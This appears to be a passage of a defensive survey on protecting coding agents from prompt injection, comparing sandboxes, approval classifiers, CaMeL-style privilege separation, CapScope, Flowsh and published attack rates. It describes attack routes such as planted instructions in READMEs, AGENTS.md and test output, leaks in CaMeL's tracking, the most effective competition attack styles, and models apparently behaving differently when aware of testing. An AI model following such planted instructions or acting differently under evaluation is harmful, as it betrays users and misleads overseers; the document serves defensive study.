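| Auto mode with the sandbox | Usually none | The same database work, unless the classifier lets it run outside | The same as in the second row for commands that stay inside; full access for those that leave |

In Manual mode, the developer sees standard commands they have typed many times. To know what they are approving, they would have to read the tests and the installation scripts of every package, including indirect dependencies. Few people would do that for a routine request.

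With the sandbox, the developer no longer has to approve the installation command itself, and mainly decides instead whether it may contact the package registry. That is easier than predicting what hundreds of scripts will do. If a package tries to reach an unfamiliar server, Claude Code prompts the developer again, and the prompt is easy to notice because there are few others.

The Docker database is harder to accommodate. The developer could let Docker commands run outside the sandbox, but a stranger's project would then influence what runs with full access. It is safer to run all of Claude Code, along with the database, in a virtual machine that contains no secrets. This takes longer to set up, but the agent can then work without interruptions.

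Auto mode lets the agent start immediately. Its default rules allow it to install packages that the project already lists, and block commands that download and execute a script. The first rule would probably have allowed NVIDIA's poisoned dependency, because that package was on the project's list. Running the tests was the riskiest request in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, and a classifier that receives only the test command has little information for judging whether it is safe.

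Auto mode may still be the better choice for someone who would otherwise approve everything. Anthropic reports that customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests, though teams that adopt it may already have been more productive. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action. Anthropic recommends that people still review important changes to live systems.

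Combining the sandbox with automatic approval gives the agent the most freedom for a given level of damage. Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval lasts only while that command runs. The installation can therefore reach the package registry, while the tests run without network access unless Claude requests a host for them too. To get this setup, the developer has to turn on the sandbox and specify which secrets to hide.

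## CaMeL and related designs: keeping what an agent reads apart from what it does

Approval prompts, sandboxes and classifiers act on a command after a model has proposed it, and that model has usually already read untrusted text. Other designs split the work between two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads that text.

### From two models to CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the basic design, which uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output in a named slot, such as "email summary 1". The privileged model can tell the software to display that slot to the user, but it never sees the contents.

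Separating the privileged model, which plans the actions, from the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, stops an attacker from choosing the actions, but the attacker can still tamper with the details. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up both and send the document, but an instruction hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

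The paper's own design, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Bob's document would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.

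2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line needs information from the notes, the interpreter gives them to the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a set type, such as an email address.

3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording its source and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags, so an address taken from untrusted notes is also untrusted.

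4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules. One rule might always allow reading the notes, and another might allow sending a document only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes two-model agents. In these agents, the program is complete before the quarantined model reads anything, so an injection can't add a tool call. It can only make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the program then uses. The rules on tool calls have to catch any wrong answer that matters, but they can't catch a false summary of a web page that the program only displays to the user.

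The guarantee assumes that the user's request contains no instructions from an attacker. In Anthropic's test, an employee started Claude Code with a prompt that included an attacker's instructions for a theft. CaMeL's privileged model could have planned that theft itself, and then only the rules could have stopped it. Somebody also has to write and update those rules. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and the risk of approval fatigue.

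The tags also have to follow information wherever it goes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first involves branches that depend on a secret. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it inside such a branch. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value reveals the result of the test. The second leak comes from the code that reruns a failed program, because CaMeL does not track that code. Whether the rules blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each rerun can reveal one more bit. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs, and on a set of banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

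A third problem arises when one agent delegates to another, as many coding agents do. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a coordinating agent protected by CaMeL copied text from a malicious website into its instructions for a second agent. The second agent also ran CaMeL, but it treated those instructions as a trusted request and planned the attacker's action. When each agent had its own CaMeL protection, all the successful attacks worked this way. No attacks succeeded after the researchers sent website text between the agents through a separate data channel.

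### Completed tasks with and without CaMeL

Most published results for CaMeL come from AgentDojo, one of the simulators that Isbarov and colleagues compared with live pipelines. AgentDojo's tasks involve email, workplace chat, travel and banking, but not programming.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defense, the agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 30.9%, and no attacks succeeded. To save money, they gave the privileged model three attempts at each program instead of ten, but they say the original CaMeL paper also reported completing only about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) got similar results with an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. The paper's own defense, which lets the agent choose its next step as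 it goes, completed 59 of the tasks.

CaMeL loses some utility because of its rules and some because it plans in advance. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the rule checks halves its utility on the banking tasks. A user who answered the interpreter's questions might recover part of that loss, but would be interrupted more often.

CaMeL also doesn't stop every attack in benchmarks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defenses on newly written cases, where 17.5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, the lowest rate in the test, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A defense that relies on a model's judgment let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Someone who can tolerate an occasional successful attack would prefer this defense, but a published attack set doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve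 against it.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six are meant to prevent untrusted text that an agent has read from triggering a harmful action.

In the strictest pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In the looser plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, then carries them out. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but not who receives it or what else the agent does.

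For large collections of documents, a separate model can read each one and return only a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect how the agent treats other files. The remaining patterns are Willison's two-model design, a program written in advance (as in CaMeL), and removing the user's prompt from the model's input once it is no longer needed. The last is for cases where the user may be the attacker.

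Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) leaves the internal design open and limits the combination of powers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. Microsoft's advice for build pipelines follows the same rule.

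Meta's coding example is an agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems. It has the second and third properties, so the company has to control the first by filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it. An agent can also switch properties partway through a task. It could research a problem on the open web without access to anything private, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. But its notes from the web would still be untrusted, and if it could still change internal systems, those notes could lead it to make a harmful change. Meta cautions that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example because a user approves a warning without reading it.

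### Fixing a bug from a public issue

Suppose a stranger opens a public issue reporting the date bug from the first section, and a maintainer asks an agent to fix it. The privileged model can write part of the plan from the maintainer's request alone.

| Step | What the agent can plan beforehand | What determines the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the issue and the code | All of it | Nothing |
| Find the faulty code | That it will have to search | The description in the issue |
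| Install the dependencies | The standard command | The README and any installation errors |
| Reproduce the crash | That it will run an example | The example in the issue and the error message |
| Change the code | Little | The existing code and documentation |
| Run the tests | The command | After a failure, the test output |
| Propose the change | All of it | Nothing |

The first attempt to run the program might fail because a package is missing, and the README might say to install an older version. After the agent corrects the date code, a test elsewhere in the program might fail because it relied on the old behavior. Nobody could have planned these steps before reading the error message, the README and the test output. Hu and colleagues consider plan-first designs poorly suited to software engineering for this reason.

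A CaMeL-style program could contain a loop that gets a patch from the quarantined model, applies it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. An injection couldn't add a tool call, but the patch is untrusted text, and running the tests executes it. A rule against running untrusted code would prevent the repair. Without one, an attacker who controls the patch can do anything the test command can, so the fixed plan offers little protection.

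The safest option Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe for coding agents has a quarantined model convert outside documentation and code into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive that conversion, but it also removes the explanations and examples, which a programmer facing an unfamiliar library often needs most.

### Letting a little information through

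Two groups tested how much an agent must know about an issue to fix the bug. Both used GPT-5.2 and problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests that check the fix.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to pass from the quarantined agent to the privileged one. The quarantined agent reads the issue, explores a copy of the project and reports the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the files and line numbers to examine. A planning agent writes three possible repairs from this report. A model that has read the issue picks one but returns only its number. The privileged agent then makes the repair on a clean copy.

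Hu and colleagues let one agent send text to another, but keep it short. Their Explore Agent reads the issue and follows the work of a Safe Agent, which runs the commands. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, which a detector checks for signs of an injection. The hint can be short because the two agents already have most of the same information.

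| Information from the issue | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (Jacob and colleagues) | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Numbers and fixed choices (Jacob and colleagues) | 45.0% | 0% |
| Everything (Hu and colleagues) | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Nothing (Hu and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters (Hu and colleagues) | 62.5% | 0% |

The agent fixed no bugs when it received no information from the issue. Numbers and fixed choices recovered about two thirds of the undefended agent's repairs, and short hints recovered all of them. However, the hints carry no security guarantee, and they roughly doubled the cost of each repair. Hu and colleagues designed an attack specifically for their system, and it succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). In a separate test, the Explore Agent forwarded the attacker's text every time. None of the 11 successful attacks worked again when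 each was rerun five times, so an attacker would need luck or many attempts.

If an agent receives only numbers and fixed choices from untrusted text, an attacker can't send it a command but can still mislead it. A false bug report could point the agent to code that has nothing wrong with it and lead it to break a security check. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection, but a maintainer who accepted the change would still be harmed.

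Both designs also treat only the issue as hostile. The privileged agent directly reads the project's files and the output of its commands, so an instruction in a README or a test result would reach it.

### Fixing permissions before reading

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that lets agents read everything but limits what each may do. First, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness then turns this prediction into fixed permissions and gives each agent only its share. The agent that runs the tests can't edit source code, which is left to a separate agent. If a poisoned test prints an instruction to replace a signing key, the agent that reads it has no permission to do so.

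The researchers planted instructions in READMEs, AGENTS.md files, agent skill files, code comments and test output, and ran each setup 75 times on five small Python bugs. The attacks succeeded in 47 runs without restrictions and in 46 under a standard list of forbidden files and commands. The list made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary project operations. A policy written for the task but shared by all the agents reduced the number to 33, and CapScope reduced it to three. All three came through AGENTS.md, the instruction file that was also the most effective route in GitInject.

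CapScope completed 68 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions. In two of its seven failures, the first model call had left out a permission that the repair needed. The restrictions raised the average run time from 145 to 316 seconds, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions. The tests used a small model, qwen3.5-flash, and simple bugs. The permissions needed for a large migration would be harder to predict from file names, so the agent would probably lack necessary permissions more often.

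### Why isolated text can still lead to dangerous code

CapScope has to let an agent run the tests, but its creators point out that the usual Python test command loads the project's own code. If that code is malicious, it runs even if no model has followed an injected instruction. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore tests poisoned repositories separately from prompt injection, using a script that runs its payload when an agent runs the tests or imports the project.

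Separating instructions from data works as long as the data is never executed. An email address can't do anything by itself, but a downloaded package becomes a program when the agent installs it. NVIDIA's poisoned dependency would get past even a perfect version of CaMeL, because the planner would include "install the dependencies" in its plan before reading anything. With 0DIN's repository, the interpreter would at least detect that the initialization command came from an untrusted README. It could then ask the developer for approval, but the developer would see the same harmless-looking command as before.

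Protection against hostile code has to limit what the code can do while it runs. A sandbox does this with fixed boundaries. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental shell from Microsoft whose boundaries depend on what a command has read. The shell runs each command in a sandbox and records every file the command opens and every site it contacts. These sources determine whether the command counts as trusted or untrusted, and whether it has handled private data. The shell holds back file changes until the command ends, then applies those that the rules allow and asks about the rest. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone. A command that has read both untrusted and private data can't contact a site that isn't allowed to receive the private data.

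Kim and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They measured attacks separately, on office and research tasks, and made the harsh assumption that an attacker controls everything the model outputs after it reads the planted text.

| Protection | Tasks completed with an approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without an approver | Successful attacks without an approver |
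|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 1.9% | 0 | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Tracking the agent but not its commands | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh's main advantage is that it requested less than a twentieth as many approvals as a system that tracked only the agent, for the same share of completed tasks. The approver in the experiment never made a mistake, but a person is more likely to read a prompt that appears only once every few tasks. Without an approver, Flowsh completed slightly fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than the standard sandbox, which the researchers modeled on Claude Code's, but it stopped the three attacks that the sandbox did not. All three were runs of the same attack, which wrote an editor configuration file.

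On the office and research tasks, Flowsh without an approver completed all 24 runs that involved only trusted data or only public data. It completed 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted text with private data, and adding an approver raised this to 21. This is close to what the Rule of Two would predict. The Terminal-Bench files counted as trusted and public, so an agent working on a company's private code while reading the web would probably need more supervision than the table suggests.

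Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer than the unrestricted shell and used 17% to 55% more tokens. It also ends every background process when a command finishes, so an agent can't start a web server in one command and test it in the next. Ending these processes caused 21 of Flowsh's 86 failures on Terminal-Bench with an approver.

Two of its settings could allow the attacks described in earlier sections. It trusts official package registries, although anyone can publish there, so installing a poisoned package may not trigger an alert. It also lets untrusted commands write inside the project folder, because otherwise an agent that has read a stranger's issue could not fix the bug. It would therefore not block a backdoor in the code, and a reviewer would have to find it.

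### Tasks that need less freedom

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a general-purpose agent can't be made reliably safe with current models, but they argue that most applications don't need one. A developer who knows the agent's job in advance can remove the capabilities the job doesn't require.

Jacob and colleagues' other experiments support this. They built a shopping agent that receives product reviews only as scores, and a scheduling agent that receives a correspondent's emails only as a list of time slots. The restrictions reduced the attack success rate from 31.7% to zero for the shopping agent and from 63.0% to zero for the scheduling agent. Neither agent completed fewer tasks than its undefended version. A time slot contains nearly everything the scheduler needs, whereas a line number omits much of what a programmer would learn from a bug report.

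By this measure, much of the work that projects give to agents is closer to scheduling than to repair. A model without tools can read a new issue and return one label from a fixed list or the number of a likely duplicate, and ordinary software can act on that answer. An agent built this way could not have installed the package in Khan's attack on Cline or copied the private README in GitLost. The project would, however, lose the agent's written first reply to the issue.

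The argument is weaker for a developer who buys a coding agent to handle tasks they can't yet predict. Each restricted design needs its own list of permitted answers, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a good one for bug reports. A project can do that work once for a job that runs on every new issue, but few developers would do it for a crash they expect to fix in an afternoon.

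## Published attack rates: how far trained resistance has come

CaMeL and similar designs are built on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction. Their safeguards can make an agent slower, reduce the number of tasks it finishes or restrict the information it can use. Developers could drop many of these limits if a model reliably ignored planted instructions. Several recent models carried out none of the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed, and two resisted both instruction-file attacks in GitInject. Those experiments were small, but AI companies now publish results from much larger ones, mostly in their system cards.

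### Training and testing

Developers teach resistance mainly by giving a model tasks in which a web page or tool result contains a planted instruction, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. This training makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, by an amount that depends on the wording, the task and the kind of agent. It doesn't create the separate input for data that Willison once hoped for.

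TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

The simplest way to test a model is with a fixed set of attacks. Models are easy to compare because they all face the same attacks, but the set quickly becomes outdated. Developers may have trained on similar attacks, and a real attacker who fails can change the wording. In an adaptive test, a person or program revises the attack after each failure, based on how the model responded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that adaptive attacks could defeat many published defenses, including some that had reported no successful attacks.

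Some tests fall between the two. Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones, so Shade has adapted to the tasks but not to the model being tested. An attacker who practiced on the new model might do better, though few real attackers have as much information about the victim's task as Shade has about its scenarios.

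### A public competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI companies and government institutes from Britain and the United States, offering $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 were for coding agents, 18 for agents with other tools, and eight for computer use, in which a model works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard.

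For the coding scenarios, the organizers copied open-source projects and adapted conversations from real coding sessions. Participants controlled one piece of text, such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without revealing the attack in its final message. A program checked whether the agent took the action, and a model graded the message.

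Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 2.5% in the coding scenarios, 3.1% in computer use and 4.8% with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lowest because the authentic conversations resembled the models' safety training. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

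The researchers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to cause. But the average includes clumsy attempts by beginners, and the count leaves out attacks that caused harm without hiding it. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and only 24% to 46% of those runs also passed the check for concealment in the final message. The rate of harmful actions is more relevant in a build pipeline, where the final message may go unread.

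More capable models were not reliably safer. Models' attack rates were only weakly related to their scores on a set of difficult science questions, and the relationship could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than general ability.

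The most effective strategy imitated a model's private reasoning. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a passage can override its role label. Another group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A less skilled attacker can copy the text of these attacks.

### Fable 5.1 and its older substitute

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times and built a fixed benchmark from the best attacks. Anthropic used the benchmark, which covers 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15. For Opus 5, released in July, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

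Most of the remaining weakness was in computer use. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases with other tools. Among models from other companies, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most had rates between 24% and 53%.

These rates depend on when attackers wrote the attacks and for which models. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, but people had not yet spent weeks trying to break Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic acknowledges that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, and it leaves them out of the comparison. The benchmark also gets harder as Gray Swan adds new attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had reported a rate of 2.0% for that model within 15 attempts, less than half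 the rate in the September card.

Shade was far more successful. It made 200 attempts in each of the 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of them worked against Fable 5.1. At least one attempt succeeded in 31 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes that scan incoming text for injections, which reduced the success rate to 2.05% and the number of scenarios with a successful attempt to 18.

An older model probably accounts for most of the difference between the two coding results. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and when one blocks a request, an earlier model answers instead. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card on the forum LessWrong, points out that every successful coding attack hit a substitute model, usually Opus 4.8. Shade had trained on earlier Claude models, which may explain its success against them. The substitution made almost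 no difference on the fixed benchmark.

Opus 5 has the same arrangement. When Anthropic tested it without the substitute in July, 0.56% of Shade's attempts succeeded, in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When the substitute was included in September, 2.68% succeeded, in 27 scenarios. The substitute, a safeguard against one kind of misuse, had apparently made the product easier to hijack. The review's author wants users to be able to choose whether a blocked request fails or goes to a more resistant model such as Opus 5. Developers could also choose Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable but had a rate of 0.3% in the same test.

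These results are no longer for Anthropic's newest model, because the company announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Coding, computer use and the browser

The July card reports tests of four models in three settings without substituting older ones, so its results better reflect the models themselves. Each cell of the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without added safeguards, then the share that succeeded with them. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. All four models used extended reasoning.

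| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |

A model's attack rate depends on the kind of task. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in coding, but without safeguards, nearly 30% of browser attacks against it succeeded. A developer who chose it for its coding result would badly underestimate the risk if the agent also browsed the web.

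The attackers and safeguards also differed between settings. In coding and computer use, Shade made 200 attempts per scenario, and the added safeguard was the scan of incoming text. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Its safeguard was auto mode, whose classifier can also block actions. That ability may explain why safeguards helped so much more in the browser. Fable 5.1 later had a similar result, with 2.64% of browser attacks succeeding without auto mode and none with it.

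Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, attacks could succeed in about 2% of such situations and a test of this size could still find none.

Earlier in 2026, the rates were much higher. VentureBeat reported that in a computer-use test of Opus 4.6, released in February, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later Anthropic card, gives the same model a rate of 80.41% in a browser test without safeguards and 7.43% with them.

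OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 vary by type of attack. In August, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, the most capable version. According to TechRepublic, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. An agent that reads public repositories is exposed to indirect attacks, so OpenAI's direct-injection rate is a poor measure of its risk.

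The three versions ranked in the opposite order on Gray Swan's benchmark. In Anthropic's July card, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Luna was also the only model that the replayed GitHub attacks could steer. The OpenAI test and the Gray Swan benchmark used different attacks and environments, so customers can't use the percentages in system cards to rank models from different companies.

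### One attempt and a thousand

A low rate per attempt can still add up. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1%, the success rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1, and *k* = 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The LessWrong review describes a thousand attempts as realistic.

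However, the formula is accurate only if every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went. This was not true in the published tests. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the actual results.

| Test without injection safeguards | Average success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 |
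| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 126 of 129 scenarios | 81 |
| Fable 5.1 with substitute, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 40 of 40 scenarios | 31 |

The formula predicts too many breaches because successes cluster in particular scenarios. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, an average of 0.54%, but all the successes were in one scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, with 200 attempts in each.

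For this reason, an average pooled over many attempts and scenarios should not be used as *p* in the formula. The rates within ten or 15 attempts have the further problem that they already include repetition. For example, using Fable 5.1's 1.0% within 15 attempts as *p* and setting *k* to 15 would give 14%, but that would be an estimate for 225 attempts, not 15.

The formula can also underestimate the danger of repeated attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who has found an attack that works therefore has a far better chance against the next victim than the original 0.5% or 1%.

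An attack that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models. Of 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. Attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, and none of those taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. Breaking a resistant model takes more effort, but the resulting attack is more valuable because it is more likely to work on other models.

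### Whether low rates justify looser limits

The LessWrong review describes prompt injection as "approaching solved". Its author thinks users can in practice assume their agents won't be hijacked, although this could change at any time, and advises keeping auto mode on for browsing.

For many developers, this is a reasonable position. The GitHub census found few attacks, so an agent on a private computer may rarely encounter one. If it encounters one a month and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of a breach within a year is about 1.2%. If the agent can reach only a test key with a low spending limit, few people would accept much inconvenience to reduce that risk.

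The risk changes when the attacker decides how many attempts to make. If an open-source project's agent responds to every new issue, an outsider can keep filing issues with almost no effort. Anthropic argues that its tests favor the attacker, because real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk detection when they try repeatedly. Neither obstacle does much to protect a project whose workflow files are public, because an attacker could copy the project, as Khan did with Cline's, test the attack a thousand times unnoticed and file only the version that worked.

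The possible damage can also grow faster than the attack rate falls. A hijacked agent that can only label issues can apply a wrong label, but Cline's triage agent offered a route to the project's publishing tokens. Reducing the chance of that outcome from 1% to 0.1% is a large improvement, but a maintainer could close that route entirely by removing the agent's shell. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low rates matter when agents process thousands of outside texts a day, and they recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from directing it.

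OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection, but its advice is similar. In March 2026, it advised developers to design systems that limit the damage from a successful manipulation instead of counting on identifying every malicious input, according to a summary by the security company Penligent.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped its behavior in 43% of Anthropic's behavioral audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5. These were not injection tests, and Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse. But a model that recognizes a staged attack might resist it more carefully than a real one buried in an ordinary bug report. OpenAI's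 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

Trained resistance also protects against only some of the attacks that come through public repositories. 0DIN's setup script, NVIDIA's poisoned dependency and the flaws in Git settings all worked even though the agent kept to the user's request. A better score on prompt injection tests may not stop such attacks, but running the whole agent in an isolated environment can contain the damage.

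Better resistance justifies relaxing some limits sooner than others. As attack rates fall, an agent that has no secrets and works in a disposable environment could reasonably browse more sites and ask for fewer approvals, because a successful attack would do little damage. Lower rates are a much weaker reason to give a publishing token to an agent that reads strangers' issues, since one successful attack could affect every user of the software.

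Testing whole products would give developers better evidence than testing models alone, because it can include the permissions, filters and substitute models that users have. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week public bug bounty in which Gray Swan invites people to attack the agent harnesses that companies ship.
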